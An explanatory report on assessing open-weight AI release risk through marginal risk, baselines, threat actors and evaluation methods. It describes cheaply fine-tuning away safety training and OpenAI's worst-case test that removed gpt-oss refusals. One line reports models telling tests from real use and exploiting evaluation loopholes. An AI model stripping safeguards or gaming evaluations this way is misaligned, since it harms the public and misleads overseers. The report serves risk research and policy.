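# Judging the risks of open-weight AI models use by use

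## What does publishing a model's weights change, and why judge it use by use?

The AI model behind a chatbot or an image generator is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training on data fixes these numbers, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. The company that trained the model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, in which case the model is closed. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run, change and pass on.

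Some people use a downloaded model to draft medical notes, and others use it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. One way to judge a release is to consider each use case separately and ask what the release adds to it. A use case is one application of a model, by a particular kind of user, for a particular purpose. Answering that question requires a baseline, which is the alternative the release is compared with, such as web search, a closed model, or an earlier open-weight model. Marginal risk is the risk that the release adds beyond the baseline, and marginal benefit is the benefit it adds.

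*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, about six months behind. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models: Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), and DeepSeek.

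### From closed service to full release

"Open" and "closed" each cover part of a longer scale of access to models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, divides this scale into seven levels. In the table below, an API is an interface that other software uses to send requests to a model.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
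|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model without holding its weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it, within licence terms | BLOOM (BigScience) |
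| Fully open | All of this, without restrictions on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

The step that matters for control is the move from offering fine-tuning through an API to letting people download the weights. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that before this step, a developer can still tighten its filters, monitor how people use the model, revoke access or shut the model down. Afterwards, it can do none of this to the copies other people hold.

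Many people call these models "open source", mostly wrongly. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) sorts the models' licences into two kinds. Permissive licences, such as DeepSeek's, let people use, modify and sell the model, while custom licences, such as the one for Meta's Llama, forbid certain uses. Few of the custom terms have come before a court, and although they may bind a company with lawyers, a fraudster can ignore them.

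How publishing a model's weights affects its safeguards depends on where those safeguards are. Filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans run on the developer's service, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this step as trivial. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can remove these. It is further training that changes how a finished model behaves, and it costs very little compared with the original training. The literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one team undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and that another stripped the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning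 API. Closed models are therefore not immune, but removal is far cheaper when the weights are public, and nobody can reverse it.

### Five properties, each with two sides

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect of publishing a model's weights into five properties. A foundation model is a general model that others build on.

Publishing a model's weights first of all broadens access to it. Meta tried to limit who could use its original LLaMA model in early 2023, and the attempt mainly showed how hard such limits are to enforce. A university group that could never pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model can still study one, and so can a criminal group. But how broad the access is depends on hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B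 needs at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost $200,000 or more without the server, while a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect the misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. (Z.ai, which publishes such models, co-wrote the framework.) It is unclear how long hardware remains a barrier for any given level of ability. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less, according to *Open-weight models*, its running list of results.

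Customisation lets a small team adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, work that the original developer may never find worthwhile. It also lets people fine-tune an image model to produce sexualised pictures of one particular person. People often republish these modified versions, called derivative models, so later users can run them without the skill needed to make them. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally, even when the data is ordinary and harmless.

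Publishing the weights also lets people run a model on their own machines. A hospital can use one without sending patients' records to an outside company. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. A fraudster who runs a model at home gets the same privacy. He can also leave out the watermark or other label that a closed service could attach to everything it generates.

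The fourth property is that nobody can recall the weights. Platforms that host models for download, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, which puts off many casual users but does not remove the copies people already have. If someone finds a flaw in a closed model, its developer can repair it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only offer an update and hope that people install it. Permanence also helps scientists, who can repeat an experiment on a model if they have kept a copy of it. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and experiments built on those versions can then no longer be repeated.

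Last, the developer can neither monitor nor moderate how people use the model. It cannot spot a pattern of abuse or help trace a particular case to whoever was responsible. But moderation also gets in the way of some legitimate work. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Some monitoring may still be possible, since many people run open-weight models through hosting companies that know which models they serve, and a developer could arrange it with them. Still, no one can see all the ways a model is used. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) could gauge the spread of Chinese models only from download counts, uploads of derivative models and the traffic of some cloud services. None of these figures shows what people used the models for, which is a serious gap for anyone who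 wants to judge a release by its uses.

### Why "cyber" is too broad

All five properties hold for every open-weight model, so they cannot by themselves distinguish a dangerous release from a harmless one. Running a model locally protects a hospital's records and also hides a fraudster. Which effect matters more depends on facts about the uses: how many hospitals and fraudsters there are, what they could do before the release, and who might stop them.

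The usual labels are too broad to capture such facts. "Dual-use" means that something has both good and bad uses, which is true of nearly any general-purpose model. "Cyber" is narrower but still covers at least three activities with little in common: finding flaws in software, writing malware (harmful programs), and phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving away money or passwords). Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers "often club together different threats" under this heading, and they ask for a separate analysis of malware.

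Their own account of flaw-finding shows why. The people who might misuse a model to find flaws range from lone hackers to states. Defenders can run the same tools on their own systems first, and many firms pay outsiders who report a flaw. Phishing targets people, and part of the defence is already in place because filters in email services and operating systems catch fake messages whoever or whatever wrote them. The two uses also require different evidence. A test of how well a model analyses code doesn't help estimate how many recipients would believe a forged email from their bank.

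The value of a safeguard varies by use. An attacker and a program's maintainer can send a closed model the same request to look for flaws in the program, so monitoring catches little and publishing the weights gives up little protection. A closed service can block sexual images of real people with some success, but that protection is lost once people can download the model. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be considerable for such images and low for automated flaw-finding. A single verdict on "misuse" would have been wrong about at least one of these uses.

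Those judgements date from February 2024, and some are going out of date faster than others. At the time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had used an open-weight model to automate the search for software flaws. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. These attacks exploited flaws that Firefox's developers already knew about, and finding new flaws is a different task, so the narrower label may need splitting too. Open-weight models' lag behind closed models also varies with the task. Epoch AI estimated it at about four months for general ability in May 2026, and in the autumn at six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

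Zhang adds that assessors have to name the threat actor, the person or group they assume will misuse the model. He describes these actors by their technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that is of no use to an amateur over a weekend might still be useful to a funded team over a year. A rating for "cyber" as a whole tends not to show which of them the assessor had in mind.

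One problem with judging use by use is that a developer still has to make a single decision, because it cannot publish weights for hospitals and withhold them from fraudsters. Somebody therefore has to combine the separate findings in the end. A single rating for a broad category combines them too, but without showing how. A harder problem, which Kapoor and colleagues concede, is that an analysis of known misuses leaves out those that nobody has thought of yet.

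### From "open or closed" to specific cases

For about a year and a half from early 2023, much of the public argument was about whether open release was a good thing at all. A dated marker of the change is a statement of 23 July 2024, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*. It came out of a meeting that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had held in Italy that April with people from AI companies, universities and civil society. Its eighteen signatories set out seven points of emerging consensus:

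1. The quarrel between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps is out of date. Both kinds of model have a legitimate place, although a small subset, mostly of future models, may need more restricted release.
2. Openness is a spectrum and serves many goals. Publishing weights is not always necessary for them, or sufficient.
3. Publishing weights tends to magnify both the good and the bad potential of a model, but individual cases can depart from this.
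4. Release decisions should depend on marginal risk and marginal benefit, with more rigorous testing for more capable models.
5. There was no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model which, in hindsight, it clearly should have kept back.
6. Decisions under this much uncertainty involve value judgements, and whoever makes them owes the public consistent and well-argued reasons.
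7. Open models are not the same thing as open-source software.

Under the first point, the signatories wrote that the real policy debate was about "how to draw practical lines in specific cases", which is close to a proposal to judge releases use by use. The agreement carries some weight because its signatories included Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron, who had helped write the paper on the five properties, as well as Elizabeth Seger, who had led a 2023 study that warned of what malicious actors could do with published weights.

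It is easy to read too much into the fifth point. The signatories called it tentative because nobody yet knew how to assess a model's overall impact, and they described small models, some of them built to do harm, as a neglected problem. The point also concerns whole releases rather than particular uses. Kapoor and colleagues had already documented real victims of sexual images made with open-weight models, and both findings can be right if the benefits of other uses were large enough. Those benefits are little comfort to the victims, which is a good reason to report the uses separately before adding anything up. The finding also dates from mid-2024, so it doesn't cover the far more capable models that companies have published since.

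Governments were reaching similar conclusions. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and it advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure. The 2026 edition warned that the total risk can still grow large even though each release may add only an acceptable amount over the one before.

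People still debate the older question, however. In July 2026, Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed blanket bans on open-weight models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett then reported on a plan for the voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt lower-cost open ones (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). By September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated a ban and declined it. In November, Meyers asked again what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out (*Where the Weight Lies*, 2026). A ban and an exemption are opposite policies, but both sort models by how a company releases them rather than by what people then do with them.

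## How is the added risk of a single misuse worked out?

Kapoor and colleagues work out the added risk of a misuse in six steps. They adapted these from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of listing who might attack a system, how they would do it and what stands in their way. An assessor takes one misuse at a time and goes through the steps in order:

1. Threat: name the misuse, the people who would attempt it and the resources they have.
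2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Existing defences: find out what already limits the harm, from spam filters to criminal law, and how well it works.
4. Marginal risk: show what open-weight models add, given the risk and the defences already there.
5. Ease of new defence: estimate how defenders will adapt, including by using the same models.
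6. Uncertainty: state the assumptions behind the answer, such as how fast models will improve or get cheaper.

The second and third steps can change the answer. For example, an open-weight language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen may add little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. In the fourth step, assessors can also compare the open release with a more restricted one, such as the same model behind an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted version would be safe, because people also get round the safeguards on closed services.

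### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies against the six steps, one study for each misuse that people commonly associate with open-weight models.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Cyberattacks (malware) | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
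| Disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four offered no evidence at all on marginal risk. The disinformation study, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not that writing was what held propagandists back. Kapoor and colleagues think that running the fake accounts and dodging moderators probably costs more. Similarly, the phishing study didn't test whether model-written messages get past the filters that catch other fake messages.

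The complete study was a 2023 paper by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff on child sexual abuse material. As a starting point, they found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined. They also showed that most of the generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, and described the weaknesses of each available defence. A full score means that the argument has all its parts, but it doesn't measure how large the harm is.

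Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study may still be right. Some of these studies never set out to compare open-weight models with anything else, so marking them down for not doing so is a little unfair. One study per misuse is also a small sample, and several of the 25 authors who did the scoring worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The result does show that the case for added risk was mostly unproven in early 2024, but it doesn't show that the added risk was small. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

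### Two cases, two verdicts

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two misuses with the same six steps. They judged the added risk to be low for automatically finding software flaws and considerable for making sexual images of real people.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups, states | Individuals and online groups who target people they know, or public figures |
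| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; people used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own use of the tools | Platforms take down known images, but the software is everywhere |
| Marginal risk | No known malicious success with open-weight models; closed services can't reliably recognise misuse | Documented victims; non-experts can use models fine-tuned on one person; closed services can enforce limits |
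| Ease of new defence | Models improve defenders' tools | Stopping the spread of the base models isn't feasible; acting against tailored models and shared images is |
| Uncertainty | Assumes defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them | Existing models stay in use; small or encrypted platforms escape moderation |
| Verdict, February 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Both harms were well established before anyone published a foundation model, so the difference between them starts with the defences rather than the existing risk. A company can look for flaws in its software with the same model an attacker uses, and it has better access to its own systems, but a woman whose classmate could alter her photograph with an image model is no better protected by being able to run that model herself.

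Comparing open models with closed ones further widens the difference between the cases. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently discovered flaw, and both models spotted it, so withholding Llama 2's weights would have done little to hinder an attacker. With images, publishing the weights gives up safeguards that prevent some misuse, and fine-tuning a model on images of one victim adds a capability that older software lacked.

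Real incidents support the verdict on images, but the low rating for flaw-finding depends largely on nobody having found a malicious case. The single code sample illustrates that rating more than it tests it. The rating also depends on defenders continuing to invest, an assumption the sixth step at least makes explicit. Evidence on cyberattacks since 2024 has made the low rating much harder to defend.

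### From a verdict to a sum

"Low" and "considerable" are hard to compare with a limit, or with each other. A rough formula forces the assessor to be more specific:

marginal risk = Σᵢ Nᵢ × (pᵢ − bᵢ) × Hᵢ

Σ means that the assessor does the multiplication for each type of threat actor *i* and adds up the results. N is the number of actors of that type who attempt the misuse in a year. Their chance of success is p with the new model and b with the baseline, so p − b is the change due to the release. H is the average harm when one succeeds.

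Tse and colleagues offer a usable list of actor types: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. The terms in the sum are not independent, because a professional team that strips a model's safeguards and republishes it raises the chance of success for every ordinary user who downloads the result. An assessor who tests only what ordinary users can do with the original model would miss this effect and underestimate their chance of success.

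The formula also leaves out some of the ways AI can help an attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) adds a factor for the number of attempts each actor makes per year, and separates three kinds of help: making an attack more likely to succeed, allowing more attacks, and making it possible to attack larger and better-defended victims. The short formula covers only the first. If a model lets a gang send ten times as many forged invoices, or target a bank instead of a corner shop, the assessor has to calculate the whole product (actors × attempts × chance of success × harm) with and without the release, and take the difference.

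Other versions break down different terms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes the chance of success depend on how long a person keeps trying, then accounts for how much time misusers are likely to spend. This matters for a model that gives little help over a weekend but a lot over six months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies each route to harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model, so the same ability can count for more if the model can be downloaded than if it is only available through an API.

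The baseline is easier to estimate than the effect of the model. For the baseline, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with how often such events have happened, adds case studies and incident reports, and has a specialist review every scenario. This works reasonably well for common crimes and badly for events that have rarely or never happened. For the model's effect, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* relies on experts to translate evidence such as benchmark scores into changes in each factor. Nobody has observed how many extra crimes follow from a few more points on a benchmark, so this step is probably the weakest in the calculation.

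Whatever the method, the added risk should be expressed as an amount of harm, not a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by noting that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

### The baseline can decide the answer

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new open-weight model would add to fraud by forged email. The numbers here are invented. There are 10,000 amateurs, who steal $2,000 each if they succeed, and 100 organised gangs, who steal $500,000 each if they succeed. With the new model, 8% of the amateurs and 50% of the gangs succeed in a given year.

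| Baseline | Amateurs' chance with baseline | Gangs' chance with baseline | Added loss, amateurs | Added loss, gangs | Marginal risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 40% | $1.2m | $5.0m | $6.2m |
| Closed model with safeguards | 3% | 48% | $1.0m | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| Earlier open-weight model | 7% | 49% | $0.2m | $0.5m | $0.7m |

In the first row, the amateurs' share is 10,000 × (0.08 − 0.02) × $2,000, or $1.2 million, and the gangs' share is 100 × (0.50 − 0.40) × $500,000, or $5 million. The closed model's safeguards stop most amateurs, but most gangs know how to get round them, so the gangs' share falls sharply in the second row.

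Total expected losses with the new model are $26.6 million in every row. But if the developer will accept at most $1 million of added loss, the release fails when compared with web search or the closed model and passes when compared with the earlier open-weight model, even though the model and the criminals are the same in each comparison.

The result is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates. If the gangs' chance of success with the closed model is 45% instead of 48%, the marginal risk in that row rises from $2.0 million to $3.5 million. A study of criminals probably couldn't distinguish 45% from 48%. Because marginal risk is often a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, it is more honest to give a range.

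Each baseline fits a different question. Comparing the model with web search shows what it adds to a world without AI, and comparing it with the closed model shows what publishing the weights adds over selling access. Comparing it with the earlier open-weight model shows what this release adds to what people can already download. This last comparison is closest to the consequence of the developer's choice, since nobody can take the earlier model back. In this example it also gives the lowest figure, so a developer who is free to pick the baseline has an obvious incentive to pick this one.

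Tse and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to how a release compares with the best closed models, with the most intensive checks for a release that exceeds them and lighter ones for a release well below. That seems a sensible way to ration effort, but it could mislead as a measure of added risk. A closed model may be much more capable and still be of little use to a fraudster whose account the company keeps banning, so a weaker model without those controls could help him more.

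OpenAI made a comparison of the third kind when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much harmful ability the models added to existing technology, because it could do so little once the weights were out. It compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three open-weight ones: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as a misuser might, but did not fine-tune the three open-weight rivals. A misuser could fine-tune those too, so the comparison, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss added.

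Many companies are less clear about which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent on whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's framework at the time placed a model in its critical category only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this would mean that once two equally dangerous models exist, neither is critical. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test in practice.

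### Small increases that add up

The best-known objection to marginal risk is that small increases add up over many releases. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the total risk of some misuse by 5% over the model before it, and everyone agrees that 5% is tolerable. After ten releases the total has risen by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and after fifteen it has more than doubled. In the fraud example, nine releases that each added $0.7 million would account for the whole $6.2 million gap between web search and the new model, yet each would have stayed under a limit of $1 million.

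This happens because each release becomes the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) singles out open-weight models and calls comparing each one only with its predecessor "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The problem is worse for open weights because nobody can recall them, so the baseline is hard to lower.

A release can also change what other companies do. Microsoft's 2025 framework compared the company's models with other tools, including available open-weight models. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI had to judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. But the formula has no term for harm from another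 company's model after that company relaxes its safeguards in response to a release.

A new model can add risk even if it only matches the abilities of an existing one. According to Williams and colleagues, such a model adds no risk of misuse only if criminals know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. None of these conditions is safe to assume. A famous company's release may reach people who had never heard of an obscure model with the same abilities, and different models can have complementary strengths. Harms from ordinary use, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people exposed.

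Other industries also use marginal risk. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes the objection more bluntly, arguing that an official concept of marginal risk can excuse unacceptable risk-taking. One commenter replied that people who build advanced AI don't justify it in those terms, and that they believe their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. Even if that is a fair account of their motives, each developer's added risk can still look small when the total risk is high. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing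 the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%, and removing any one developer lowers it only to 96%, so each could truthfully claim to add about three percentage points.

The 63% figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Growth like this can't continue forever, because the chance of success can't exceed 100% and the number of fraudsters is limited. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 points out that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. A release that helps defenders more than attackers would lower the total. The objection shows that a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result without anyone noticing, but people have to measure whether that has happened for a given misuse.

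### Keeping track of the total

One reply is to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. In the fraud example, this would be close to the web search row, and the growth from release to release would be easy to see. But a fixed baseline gets harder to estimate every year, because people who work without AI become difficult to find and fraudsters no longer face the email filters of 2023. Using one also means attributing harm to the newest model that would continue without it. In the example, cancelling the release would prevent $0.7 million of losses a year, not $6.2 million.

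The 2025 report's answer is to set a stable level of tolerable risk before anyone compares models. This only helps if the limit applies to total risk, because a fixed limit on what each release may add lets the total creep upwards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge the likelihood and severity of a system's harms, before and after safeguards, against criteria set in advance. To apply a limit on total risk, AI companies would have to estimate it, and the difficulty of doing so is part of why they have moved towards marginal risk.

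Tse and colleagues make the more modest proposal that developers periodically check whether the build-up of capabilities across releases has shifted the point at which publishing becomes too risky. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, use of tools or form of release, instead of relying on an earlier assessment. But one developer can see only part of the build-up, and a review can't undo a release, though it can inform the next decision and help direct money towards defences. Williams and colleagues think the build-up is especially likely to go unnoticed without a regulator or some other body that monitors the total.

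These replies work best together. An assessor can report the marginal risk against the latest comparable open-weight model, to inform the current decision, and against a fixed date, to show how risk is changing across successive releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they used, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

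People can accept all of this and still disagree about what to do once the total risk is over the limit. Someone who weighs the consequences of each decision separately will point out that refusing the next small increase prevents very little, and that the effort would do more good if it went into better defences. Since every developer can reason this way, the total keeps rising until some rule binds them all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse form of the same problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

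The sum counts a misuse as zero if nobody has thought of it yet. Tse and colleagues propose two partial remedies. The first is to set the level of ability that triggers concern lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, as a margin of safety, though it is hard to say how wide that margin should be. The second is to watch for abuse of comparable closed services, where the provider can see what people are doing, and infer from it what others may be doing with downloaded copies. This can reveal a misuse nobody had foreseen, but only after it has begun, and by then the weights may already be public.

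## How do testers find out what a misuser could get from the weights?

The hardest term to determine in the marginal-risk formula is p, the chance that a misuser succeeds with the new model. Nobody can observe p before a release, so developers and outside testers estimate it with four methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
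| Automated capability tests | The model and a fixed set of questions or computer tasks | A score, often next to experts' scores | How the model compares with others on the same tasks | Whether a person could turn the answers into harm |
| Expert red-teaming | The model and specialists who play the misuser | Examples of the help they got, and their view of its value | That the model gives a particular kind of dangerous help | That a more patient expert would find nothing worse |
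| Uplift trials | Two similar groups of people, one with the model and one with baseline tools | The difference in success between the groups | How much the model helps people like the participants | How much it helps people with other skills or more time |
| Worst-case testing | A copy of the model that testers have modified as a capable misuser might | Results for the modified copy | How much modification adds | What a richer or cleverer misuser could add |

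In worst-case testing, testers modify a copy of the model, then evaluate that copy with one or more of the other three methods.

Automated tests are the easiest to repeat. Zhang gives the example of the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that virologists with doctorates wrote about practical laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that the score will be too high if the training data contained similar questions. Scores can also be too low, because a model that refuses to answer can score zero on questions it could have answered correctly.

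A score also depends on how many attempts the testers allow. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, or 23% for five attempts and over 99% for a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again, so the true gain is smaller. Still, the choice between five attempts and a hundred can decide whether a model looks dangerous.

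In red-teaming, an expert can follow up a vague answer or try another approach, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. Zhang reports that the emerging view in Anthropic's red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model speeds up research but can't produce truly new insights. Different experts, or the same ones with better equipment, might have reached a different view.

Uplift trials come closest to the formula, because the group with the model provides an estimate of p and the comparison group provides one of the baseline chance, b. In a trial from March 2026 that Zhang describes, novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only web search. Answering questions is still far from causing harm, and trials on harder tasks need many people. With 50 people in each group and success rates of 20% and 10%, the 95% margin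 of error on the ten-point difference is about 14 points, so the model might have made no difference. If participants use the version of an open-weight model that the developer released, the trial can also understate the help available to a misuser, because that version refuses some requests and a real misuser could download one that doesn't.

All four methods are better at detecting danger than at establishing safety. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang quotes him. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* adds that models now more often distinguish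 tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

### Why testing the released model gives only a lower bound

A company that keeps its model closed can test roughly the system people will use. With open weights, a misuser can modify the model, and will presumably use whichever works best for him, the original or a modified version. A test of the released model therefore shows the least he could get from the weights. To find out how much more he could get, somebody has to try modifying them.

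Testing only the released version of a model can greatly understate what a misuser could get from its weights. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy given further training beat the approximate expert score of 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company's study of the model, attributes most of the gains in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of a web browser.

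Refusal rates have the same problem. The developers of the Gemma and Llama models, for example, estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. These rates give some indication of what a casual user could get from the unmodified model, but very little indication of what someone willing to modify it could get.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make this laborious. Designers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more. But when other researchers attacked such methods, the best result Casper and colleagues could find was resistance to several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only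 minutes and cost only tens of dollars in computing, although it is unclear how hard it would be to get suitable training data.

Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow. They therefore want developers to estimate the gap before training begins, and they call worst-case testing necessary before an open-weight release.

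### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers first described a misuser who has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a model of this class from scratch. They then took that role by training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release, with OpenAI's most effective in-house methods.

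OpenAI made three kinds of modified copy of the model and released none of them. The first refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The second also had extra training in biology with a web browser, and the third had extra training on hacking exercises. OpenAI left out another danger it tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because it judged that the model was far from the level of concern and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

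The level of concern is "High" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Besides the three open-weight rivals, the main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

The biology results were mixed:

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
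|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, level with the open-weight rivals |
| Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3, comparable with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36% | Below the experts, clearly above all three open-weight rivals |

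The fine-tuned copy did worse than o3 on everything except tacit knowledge. That exception is uncertain, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 ahead on the same test. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card used the released one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests. On average, the modified copies performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

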